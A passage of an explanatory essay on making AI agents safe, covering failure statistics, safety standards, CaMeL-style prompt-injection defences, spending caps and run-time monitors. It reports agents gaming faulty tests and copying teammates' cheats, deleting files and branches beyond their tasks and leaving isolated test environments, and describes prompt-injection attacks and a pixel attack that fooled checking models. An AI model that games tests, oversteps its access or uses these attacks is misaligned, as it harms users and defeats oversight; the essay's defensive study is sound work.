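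The search found all four known incidents, but it could still be missing half of all such incidents. If it misses a fraction $m$ of incidents, the chance of finding all four is $(1-m)^4$, which stays above the 5% threshold used earlier until $m$ reaches 53%. The four were also not a fair test, because the people who designed the search already knew about them. And because the search looked for internet access, it would not find an agent that deleted the wrong files on a company's own network.

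Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not predict the incidents. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no intended solution within scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. In the formula above, $s$ was greater than zero and nobody had measured $q$. Anthropic has since added such a test and is extending others to cover runs of thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents. It thinks other gaps are likely to remain.

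### Why tests of single agents may not hold for groups

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but runs are not independent when agents can see one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid forbade the agents to write code to suit particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

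Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents got a working method from the record, as well as apparent permission. Vaid also planted one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

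Suppose tests of single agents show that one in 1,000 cheats. In a group of 256, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 23\%$$

and the others may then copy it. The single-agent tests could measure the first number accurately and still give no hint of the copying.

Working in a team does not by itself make agents cheat. In the first round of one experiment, when there was no earlier work to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated even when working alone, and without it only 4 of 68 team agents did.

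The results may not apply to other work or other models. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks of 256 moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, a company that plans to run agents in groups has good reason to follow Vaid's recommendation to test them in groups and let them see one another's graded work.

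### Two methods for hazards without a malfunction

Carmakers already have methods for harm that occurs when nothing is broken. For example, an emergency braking system can mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake hard even though every part works as designed. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such hazards but not malfunctions, which another standard covers. It attributes the braking hazard to a weakness in the system's specification or performance that a "triggering condition", here the road sign, brings out. For the agent that deleted the price records, the triggering condition was a full disk.

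The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For an agent that sends a monthly sales report, the areas might contain:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the report saves normally | Area 2: a sales figure is missing and the agent may invent one |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a recipient has changed their name and the agent copes | Area 3: the disk is full and the only copy of some old records is in a folder the agent can clear |

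Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. For example, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes generating difficult layouts in a simulator to test an autonomous system's navigation. When a layout makes the system break its safety limits, an unknown hazard becomes known, and engineers can work on a fix that moves it from area 2 to area 1.

ISO 21448 also requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of unintended braking, which must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers caused one such collision every million kilometres (an invented figure), the rule of three would require three million kilometres of test driving without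 any unintended braking. For highly automated cars, the required distances become infeasible to drive. The paper reviews ways to reduce the test driving and finds none that could fully replace it.

This scheme is harder to apply to agents. A carmaker can restrict a driving system to certain conditions, such as motorways in daylight, and traffic statistics give it a benchmark for acceptable risk. Few companies could list the conditions under which an office agent will work, and there are no comparable statistics on how often office workers delete the wrong file.

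System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find dangerous actions without estimating how often they occur. A 2021 draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, includes an annex on using it for automated vehicles. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. For each action in that structure, they ask when taking it, omitting it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon would be unsafe. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe action.

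In the sales report example, one loss would be the destruction of records that the company needs. The manager directs the agent, the agent directs the file system, and the manager learns only that the report has arrived. One of the agent's actions is deleting a file, which is unsafe when no other copy exists. An analyst can identify this unsafe action without imagining what might prompt it, such as a full disk or a legal dispute. This makes the approach considerably better than listing scenarios for covering failures that nobody has thought of.

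Barrett and colleagues stress that a hazard can arise even when every AI in a system operates exactly as its developers trained it. Their method does not yet fully cover systems with several agents, so it could miss the copying that Vaid found. It also relies on imagination, because an analyst who lists "edit a calendar entry" as an action still has to realise that an edit can carry a message to somebody. But the analyst only has to consider each tool, which is far less work than considering every sequence of tool calls.

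### Staged release and near-miss reporting

Releasing an agent to a small group of users tests it on real tasks while limiting how many people it can harm. Anthropic told NIST that it first released Claude in Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser, to about 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic used what it learned from them to build safeguards before offering the product to all paying users.

The rule of three shows what a company gains by growing in stages. Suppose one stage has $n$ tasks and no harm, and the next has $g$ times as many tasks. The rate of harm is at most about $3/n$, so the expected number of harmful tasks in the next stage is at most

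$$gn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3g$$

With tenfold growth, this is 30 harmful tasks, whether the company grows from 1,000 tasks to 10,000 or from one million to ten million. If the company stops to fix any failures it finds, it never has to risk thousands of them at once.

This works only if the early users resemble the later ones. Anthropic chose its most experienced users for the Chrome release, which was probably safer, but beginners may word their requests differently and notice fewer mistakes. Some harm also appears only after a stage has ended. In the sales report example, it took four months for anyone to notice that the price records were missing. Drug regulators have the same problem, because some side effects appear only after a drug is on sale.

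Near-miss reporting collects events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder when there was a backup. If one wrong deletion in 50 destroys something irreplaceable, a company that records every wrong deletion will see 49 harmless ones for each serious loss. The records also provide the failure log required for the Good–Turing estimate. Since 1976, pilots in the US have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA rather than by the regulator that could penalise them.

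Reports can help other companies too. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then urged other AI developers to do the same. It described its review as a blameless postmortem, an investigation that looks for causes and fixes without assigning personal blame, and it has promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour. But companies have reasons to keep embarrassing events private, so public reports are better for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

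### Who should bear the burden of proof

In *It's time to press pause*, Nageswaran (2026), the Indian government's chief economic adviser, argues for much more testing before agents go into wide use. Nageswaran draws on *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents to find failures they would not have known to look for. They documented 11 successes, in which agents disclosed medical records, wiped email servers and ran in loops for nine days.

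Nageswaran argues that if nobody can list the ways a technology may fail, regulations can cover only the failures already discovered. The burden of proof should therefore fall on those who want to deploy it. Before agents enter wide use in high-stakes settings, developers should put them through long adversarial tests in isolation. If those tests reveal too many severe and irreversible failures, agents in their current form should not go into wide use. Nageswaran compares this to the standards regulators apply to aircraft and drugs.

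In its comments to NIST, Anthropic favours learning from limited use. It recommends careful iteration "rather than either waiting for perfection or accepting unmanaged risk", and argues that overly restrictive rules would sacrifice much of the economic benefit of agents. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The statistics support at least some real use. Even a long series of hostile tests run in isolation can leave out the situation that matters. No test can prove that unknown unknowns are absent, so nobody could meet a burden of proof that required it. Isolation can also fail, as it did when Anthropic's models reached real companies during tests. The failures in *Agents of Chaos* came from people trying to cause them, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

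Nageswaran's stronger argument is that the people harmed by mistakes often had no say in the decision to deploy. The first Chrome users could decide whether to try the agent, but the people it emailed could not. A staged release limits how many people an agent can harm, but not how badly it can harm one of them. Learning from use is reasonable for an agent that can misplace a calendar entry, but much harder to defend for one that can change a hospital patient's prescription.

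The comparison with drugs supports both sides. Drug companies also learn from limited use, by giving a new drug to a few volunteers and then to larger groups. But a regulator decides whether they may sell the drug, whereas Anthropic decided for itself when to expand the Chrome release. Nageswaran does not say how much testing would be enough. But under the rule of three, a regulator willing to accept one serious error in 100,000 tasks could require 300,000 tasks without one, drawn from the work the agent would actually do.

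## Fixed limits on what an agent can do

A company can limit its agent's refunds without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. If the payment software refuses any refund above $200, the limit holds whether the agent has misread a request, improvised a way around an obstacle or followed instructions that somebody hid in an email. The limit is deterministic because ordinary code outside the model compares the refund with $200 and gives the same answer every time for the same amount.

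Many commenters asked NIST for controls like this. Wallsten and Oh Lam list a deterministic enforcement layer among the most common concrete requests. The AI search company Perplexity, the security firm CrowdStrike, the software company Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum all argued for at least one such layer outside the model, largely because of prompt injection. Two think tanks cited attacks that adapted to models' defences and got past them more than 90% of the time.

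BSA's objection to rule-based controls, which Cybersecurity Dive reported, is fair for a rule that has to decide whether a customer deserves a refund, but not for one that only caps refunds at $200.

Writing the cap into the agent's instructions is much weaker than enforcing it outside the model. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe a demonstration refund agent and a customer who demands $10,000 for a damaged $149 order. They argue that telling the model never to refund more than the order total does not solve the problem, because injected text can override the instruction, someone can weaken it while editing the prompt, and a new version of the model may treat it differently. So they put a check between the model and the database.

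The sample check has a bug. It blocks any update to an order unless the text of the update contains "149.00". That stops a refund of 10000.00, but it also blocks a correct refund of 60.00 and allows one of 9149.00, which contains the same characters. The code is only a teaching example, but a reviewer can find the fault by reading one line and fix it by comparing numbers instead of text. Nobody can find and fix a model's tendency to be generous that way.

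### Making the agent write its script first

An agent works more like scripted software if it has to write down all its steps before it starts and then stick to them.

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a design with two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and selects which tools to use, but is never given emails, web pages or anything else a stranger might have written. A quarantined model processes that material but has no tools. If an email contains the instruction "forward everything to this address", only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no way to forward anything.

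*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in Willison's own design. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without detecting the error.

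The researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, fixed this in a 2025 system called CaMeL. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.
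2. An interpreter, which is scripted software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that says recipients must be trusted. If the address is on the user's approved list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

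Hayum and colleagues describe an attack on a similar request. Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to send the reply to an attacker and include the user's calendar for the week. The program has no line that opens the calendar, so that part of the attack fails. The quarantined model may still return the attacker's address, but the policy check blocks it.

The labels can also record who may read each piece of data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rule. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then a result $z$ that draws on both $x$ and $y$ gets the label

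$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

and the agent may send $z$ only to people in $R(z)$. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the team's budget, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the offer letters, then a salary worked out from both may go only to Ben and Carla.

In Anthropic's salary example, this simple rule would keep the figure from anyone who couldn't open all the documents, even if nobody at the company had thought of subtracting one number from another. An employee who could open them all could still get the figure. The rule also depends on correct labels, and companies' sharing settings are often messy.

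### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results for CaMeL and related defences. The standard test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded.

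So CaMeL lost about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do, which seems a small loss for that much protection. Other studies found larger losses. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from deterministic defences at up to 30% on the same benchmark. When Narisetty and colleagues ran a different defence, Progent, with a small open model, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

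Kolluri and colleagues also think the usual comparison is unfair because it counts the defended agent as failing whenever it needs a person's approval, while the undefended agent may do anything without approval. Companies often make undefended agents ask before consequential actions. Compared with agents restricted in this way, a basic form of data-flow control reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

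Some tasks don't fit a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague has emailed, the privileged model can't write the steps, because they are in an email it isn't allowed to read. FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, lets the planning model read such material when necessary, but treats everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted and blocks many of its actions. A person can also vouch for the email, which is sensible for a list from a colleague but risky for one from a stranger.

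Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes eleven researchers who openly acknowledge that securing agents this way limits their usefulness. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", so a company that bought an agent for its flexibility loses some of that flexibility.

The loss is larger when an agent works a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of work. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write instructions for everything that might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with about 52 lines and 5 calls in AgentDojo. Roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt.

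The adapted system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. With a single attempt, it completed 28% of the same tasks. COBRA, a newer design from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), completed 36 of the 86 tasks that both systems tried, while the adapted CaMeL completed 22. The performance lost to fixed plans is shrinking, though COBRA still failed more than half the tasks.

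An agent that saves notes between requests needs further protection, because an instruction hidden in Monday's email could take effect on Friday, when nobody remembers where the note came from. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach by keeping the labels on saved material, so text from an untrusted email remains untrusted in later requests.

The labels can miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. Suppose a plan books the large meeting room if an offer letter mentions a salary above $100,000, and the small room otherwise. The booking doesn't contain the salary, but anyone who knows the plan can tell from the room whether the salary is above $100,000. Ten such yes-or-no choices can distinguish 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possibilities, enough to narrow a salary in a $100,000 range to within about $100. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES deliberately doesn't track these leaks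 so that it stays usable. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks in its own system.

### Why a protected plan can still be wrong

CaMeL keeps third-party text away from the plan, but the plan still depends on how a model interprets the user's request. Kolluri and colleagues state that such systems assume the user, the planning model and the tools are all trusted.

If a privileged model misread the user's request to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person, it would write a program to delete every message that fits either description. The decision would carry a trusted label and satisfy the policy because no stranger influenced it, so the interpreter would delete all 970 messages.

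*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a user says "email Mike about the project update" and the agent picks the wrong Mike. If both Mikes are in the user's contacts, a check for trusted recipients lets the message through. A label listing who may read the update would stop the message, but only if somebody had labelled the update and left the wrong Mike off the list.

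A fixed plan would have worked much better for the agent with the sales report. The plan would presumably have been to compile the report, save it and send it to the regional heads. With no step for deleting files, the program would have stopped when it ran out of disk space. The manager would have got an error message instead of a report by 9 a.m., which is annoying but much less harmful than losing the only record of the prices.

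That protection disappears if the agent may write a new plan whenever the old one fails, or if the privileged model includes a contingency such as "if the disk is full, delete old exports". Foerster and colleagues point out that people can at least inspect a plan before it runs. An engineer might notice that line in a 50-line program, but a sales manager with 213 lines to read and a report due in half an hour probably wouldn't.

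CaMeL also does not protect the content of what an agent writes. A poisoned document can still lead to a misleading summary, because writing a summary is not a forbidden action. For the same reason, CaMeL does not stop the quarantined model from summarising a harmless document badly.

### Limits on consequences

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework developed partly at Singapore's government technology agency, distinguishes controls that make a failure less likely from controls that reduce its impact. A cap on refunds reduces impact, so its designers only have to consider what a failure could lead to, whereas designers of a system like CaMeL have to consider how one might start.

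Limits on consequences are especially useful against failures nobody anticipated. An agent might pay a wrong refund for more reasons than anyone could list, but the company may have only one or two ways of paying out money, and a limit placed there applies whatever the reason for the mistake.

OpenAI suggests three ways to describe what an agent could do. The reachable surface covers what the agent can read or change, which tools it can use, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious action the agent can complete before a person or another system has to make a separate decision.

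For a refund agent, the reachable surface might include order records, customers' emails, the payment system and an outgoing mailbox. The effective blast radius would include every wrong refund the limits permit and any private information the agent could email to the wrong customer. If a supervisor has to approve further refunds once the day's total reaches $10,000, then $10,000 is the maximum completed effect for money. The maximum effect of the agent's emails has to be assessed separately and may be worse.

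The first thing to limit is the agent's access. OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials, each covering a particular resource and action. This applies least privilege to each task. In the sales report example, the agent needed to delete its own temporary files. A credential that covered only files created during that task would have protected the price records, even though its issuer would not have known that they mattered.

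Short-lived credentials also help after something has gone wrong, because they soon expire. But stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate steps. OpenAI warns that a token may remain valid at another service after the task has ended, and that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way.

Limits on individual purchases don't cap total spending. Díaz and colleagues describe a rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user's confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. An agent could make six purchases of $90 each, $540 in total, without reaching either threshold. It might do this without trying to evade the rule, because the task seemed to require six items. Applying the thresholds to a running total for the task or the day would catch this, and Google's design allows rules that take earlier actions into account.

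Network limits restrict where data and commands can go. Saboo and Dong's refund agent writes small programs to calculate deductions. Each runs in a sealed environment with no network connection and is limited to 64 megabytes of memory and five seconds, so a faulty program can't send customer records anywhere or stay stuck in a loop. Cognition, a coding-agent company, urged NIST to favour virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container.

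These limits depend on somebody setting them correctly. The four Claude incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026 happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A deterministic limit works every time once it is switched on, but it is worth checking from inside the environment that it is on.

The other approach is to make actions reversible. Hayum and colleagues rate draft emails and pending code changes as less risky than money transfers or deletions. Companies can often turn a riskier action into a less risky one. A deletion tool can move files to a bin, a mail server can hold outgoing messages for an hour, and a coding agent can propose a change without being able to put it into the live product.

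How long to keep deleted data depends on how long people take to notice a mistake. A bin that emptied after 30 days would not have saved the price records, because the lawyers did not look for them until four months later. Keeping 40 gigabytes for a year costs roughly $10 at typical cloud prices, so a longer period would have been easy to justify. However, the company may be legally required to delete personal data permanently.

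### A refund agent and its 39 colleagues

Suppose a shop limits its agent to $200 per refund and 50 refunds a day, and a supervisor reviews the refunds every evening. The most the agent can pay out wrongly before the review is

$$50 \times \$200 = \$10{,}000$$

This figure is the same whether the agent is highly capable, confused or under an attacker's control, provided that the payment system enforces both limits and offers no other way to send money.

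Now suppose the shop runs 40 of these agents, each with the same limits. Together they can pay out

$$40 \times \$10{,}000 = \$400{,}000$$

before anyone looks. If the supervisor is away for a three-day weekend, the figure becomes $1.2 million. Each agent's limits look modest, and somebody who approved them one agent at a time might never have added them up.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 40 agents are more likely to reach that total than 40 human clerks. If a new version of the model misreads the returns policy, or somebody puts the wrong price list in a shared folder, all 40 agents may start paying the wrong refunds within minutes.

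The shop can add a limit for the whole group. If the agents normally pay 800 refunds a day averaging $45, or $36,000 in total, a shared cap of $60,000 would leave room for a busy day and reduce the worst case by 85%. But the software has to check the total and add the new refund in a single step. If 40 agents all read the total as $59,800 at the same moment and then pay $200 each, the group goes over its cap by $7,800.

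Real customers may also hit the cap. On the first working day after Christmas, the shop could easily owe more than $60,000 in refunds, and the agents would start refusing refunds that people are entitled to. Someone with the authority to raise the limit has to be at work that day. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives. A manager who has to apologise to 300 customers may be tempted to remove the cap.

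Caps are also poor at stopping small losses. If 5% of the money the agents pay out each day goes on refunds they should have refused, the shop loses $1,800 a day and never comes near the cap. Over a year, that is $657,000, more than the $400,000 the agents could have paid wrongly in one day. To find those refunds, somebody has to look at individual cases.

A cap limits only the kind of harm it measures. The refund agent that promised to compensate a customer for lost data spent nothing at first, so there was no payment to count against the cap. To work out the agent's effective blast radius, or how much harm it could do, the shop has to list all the ways the agent can affect the business or commit it to something, including through what it writes in emails. This is easier than listing every possible cause of a mistake, but people still leave things out.

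### Harm that no cap can undo

A shop can sometimes recover a mistaken refund, and if it can't, it knows how much it lost. But a hospital can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis to a former spouse. Even if it apologises, pays compensation and deletes its own copy of the message, the former spouse will still know the diagnosis.

Limiting the number of emails an agent can send does little to stop it from disclosing sensitive information. Under a limit of 50 emails a day, a reminder about opening hours and a spreadsheet of 10,000 medical records each count as one email. A limit on attachment size would stop the spreadsheet, but a five-word email could still reveal something very damaging about a person.

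OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it goes out. The approval limits what the agent can send in replies, but the agent still has the information it read, which could leave by another permitted route, much as the message in Anthropic's calendar example left in a meeting invitation. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what such an agent can read and what it can send. For example, an agent that answers questions about delivery dates does not need access to payment histories.

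Like disclosure, several other actions can do harm the first time an agent takes them. An agent may agree to a contract, publish an accusation, send a cruel message to a customer, or change a prescription that a patient then takes. A cap on such actions can limit how many people are harmed, but it can't protect the first. The fixed limit therefore has to apply before the action, either by withholding the tool from the agent or by requiring a person's approval.

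The hospital could forbid its agent to change prescriptions, and for now this may be the right decision. But if the agent would have caught dangerous drug combinations that tired doctors missed, the rule will leave some patients worse off. A fixed limit blocks a tool's good uses along with its bad ones, and the benefits it prevents don't appear in incident reports.

### Adding a second layer

Many companies want both fixed rules and AI models as safeguards, because rules are too crude to catch every bad action and models are too unreliable to trust to stop the worst ones. Google's approach, as Díaz and colleagues describe it, has two layers. The first is a policy engine, scripted software that intercepts each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The second uses AI models to judge context, for example by looking for signs of an attack or predicting whether a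 plan will end badly.

Díaz and colleagues conclude that neither simple rules nor models are enough alone. An agent that emails somebody after reading a document may be doing exactly what the user wanted or leaking confidential data, and a simple rule can't tell which. A model may be able to tell, but a new kind of attack can fool it. OpenAI adds that a model's advice should never be the only protection against an outcome that must not happen automatically.

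Two layers can be far better than one, but the benefit depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each layer misses one harmful action in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats both layers at once. The shared cause accounts for 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other nine-tenths of the failures remain independent, so the total is

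$$0.001 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.00108$$

or about once in 900. A fairly small overlap makes the pair about eleven times worse than the simple multiplication suggests. Engineers use this calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup equipment in nuclear power stations, where one flood can stop two pumps.

A third layer would hardly help if the same cause defeated it too. The chance of all three layers failing independently would be less than one in a million, but the chance of a shared failure would stay at one in 1,000. Halving the overlap from 10% to 5% would help more, cutting the failure rate for two layers to about one in 1,700.

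Foerster and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit actions that an agent's fixed plan allowed. Their plans stopped attackers from adding new actions, but an attacker could still put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that the agent's routine step for closing such notices took it to a malicious site. The researchers added a check by different models because they expected that a trick that worked on one model would often fail on another. They got past this check too by altering the pixels of an advertisement so that the first model gave an answer that the checking models accepted as legitimate.

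In that case, an attacker deliberately looked for weaknesses in both layers. Both layers can also fail by accident, from a single cause. If the policy engine and the checking model rely on the same out-of-date contact list, both will approve an email to somebody who left the company in March. If the agent and its checker are versions of the same model, they may misread "and" in the same way.

People can also cause overlap by leaving out one layer because they trust another. In the four Claude incidents, the prompts did not include a scope, so there was no second layer when the isolation failed.

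A spending cap in the payment system and a model that reads customers' emails probably share fewer causes of failure than two models do, because the cap doesn't read anything. This is a good reason to make at least one layer deterministic, but both layers may still fail together if the same employee configures them and makes mistakes in both.

A company that wants to rely on a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 can test the layers together. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 harmful test actions with no joint failure to support that rate. If a tenth of the failures shared a cause, the same test should produce about 32 joint failures, so the overlap would be hard to miss. But the test actions would have to include the shared cause, and the people choosing them may well have overlooked it when they built the layers.

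## Checking actions while the agent works

A payment system can refuse any refund above $200, but it can't determine whether a customer deserves a $60 refund, because that depends on the customer's emails and the shop's policy. Permissions have the same weakness. The agent with the sales report had permission to delete files in the folder, and the deletion looks wrong only when compared with the manager's request for a report. A run-time check makes that comparison before the action takes effect. The checker can be a person or a monitor, which is a program or model that watches an agent's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or block an action.

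### What a monitor sees and does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an alternative in which a second model decides whether to approve them. Anthropic had logged incidents in which the agent caused trouble for the company's own staff. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of code) from a shared server. It also copied an engineer's login token to a computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database.

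Most actions never reach the monitor. The software lets the agent read files, because reading changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can undo those edits. The monitor checks nearly everything else, such as system commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. It then compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and what the user asked for. The monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it makes a slower second pass, reasoning in writing before it decides.

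The monitor can compare an action with the user's request, which a permission rule cannot do. Its instructions are to treat what the user asked for as authorised, and whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tries to delete it. The monitor should block the deletion because the user never named that job and it may belong to a colleague.

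By the same standard, a monitor should have stopped the agent with the sales report, because the manager had asked for a report and the agent was about to delete files it had not created. The monitor would not have needed to know that the old exports mattered to a legal dispute.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor because they can be persuasive but wrong. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor was also worse at detecting overeager actions when it could read the explanations and tool results. Without this information, however, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up. A monitor that sees only actions can also miss harm that happens in the reasoning. For example, the agent that worked out a colleague's salary only opened documents and did the subtraction in its reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning might have noticed the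 subtraction.

When a monitor flags an action, the software around it can block the action, refer it to a person, or just record it. Claude Code first blocks the action and tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter monitor for the company's own tests, which blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Recording alone does not prevent harm the first time, but it lets the work continue, and an investigator can use the records to find patterns across many tasks.

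### Unusual actions and unwanted ones

Security teams already use anomaly detection, which models normal activity and flags departures from it. If the sales agent usually deletes 200 megabytes of temporary files each month, a 40-gigabyte deletion is 200 times the usual amount. Even a crude detector would flag it without any information about the task.

The same detector would miss the deletion of a 150-megabyte folder of price records, and it would raise an alarm even if the manager wanted 40 gigabytes of old video deleted. It also needs a history of normal activity, which an agent on a new kind of task doesn't have. Anomaly detection works better on scripted software because scripts do the same few things every day, while an agent may do the same task differently each time, so its range of normal activity is wide.

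In comments to NIST, Anthropic objected that the agency's guidance on detecting incidents relies on signs such as stolen credentials and odd network traffic, and so would miss an agent that has valid credentials but pursues the wrong goal. But the same comments list monitoring for anomalous behaviour among the established practices that companies can use on agents. That seems right, because anomaly detection takes few resources and works well on runaway loops and floods of requests.

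A model that judges purpose needs to be told the purpose, though it needs no history. When the user asked the agent to delete last month's emails "and" one person's emails, a monitor would have had only the same ambiguous sentence and might have read it the same way. For hacking tests, Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell their monitors the scope of the exercise. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access", which may be false.

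### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million actions will include about 10 harmful ones, and the monitor will catch nearly all of them. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged action is harmful is therefore

$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 999{,}990} \approx 1\%$$

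A person who spends two minutes on each alarm would need about 33 hours to find ten harmful actions. After a few hundred false alarms, that person has good reason to expect the next one to be false. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training work. Automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so models kept training in those environments for longer than they should have.

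Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more harmful action in every ten million actions but would not reduce false alarms. Cutting the share of harmless actions that are flagged to 0.01% would help much more, leaving about ten false alarms for each harmful action caught.

A company can also send fewer harmless actions to the monitor. If fixed rules clear 95% of actions in advance, and all the harmful ones are among the other 5%, the monitor examines 50,000 actions in every million and raises about 50 false alarms instead of 1,000. This is a good reason to let an agent read files unchecked, but the rules can also clear harmful actions. They would do so in the salary case, where every step was a file read or a subtraction.

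Real monitors do worse than the one in this example. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff's work, the first pass of the Claude Code monitor wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two passes together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the second pass also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which the agent overstepped, the first pass alone missed 6.6% and the full monitor missed 17%. With so few cases, the full monitor's true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

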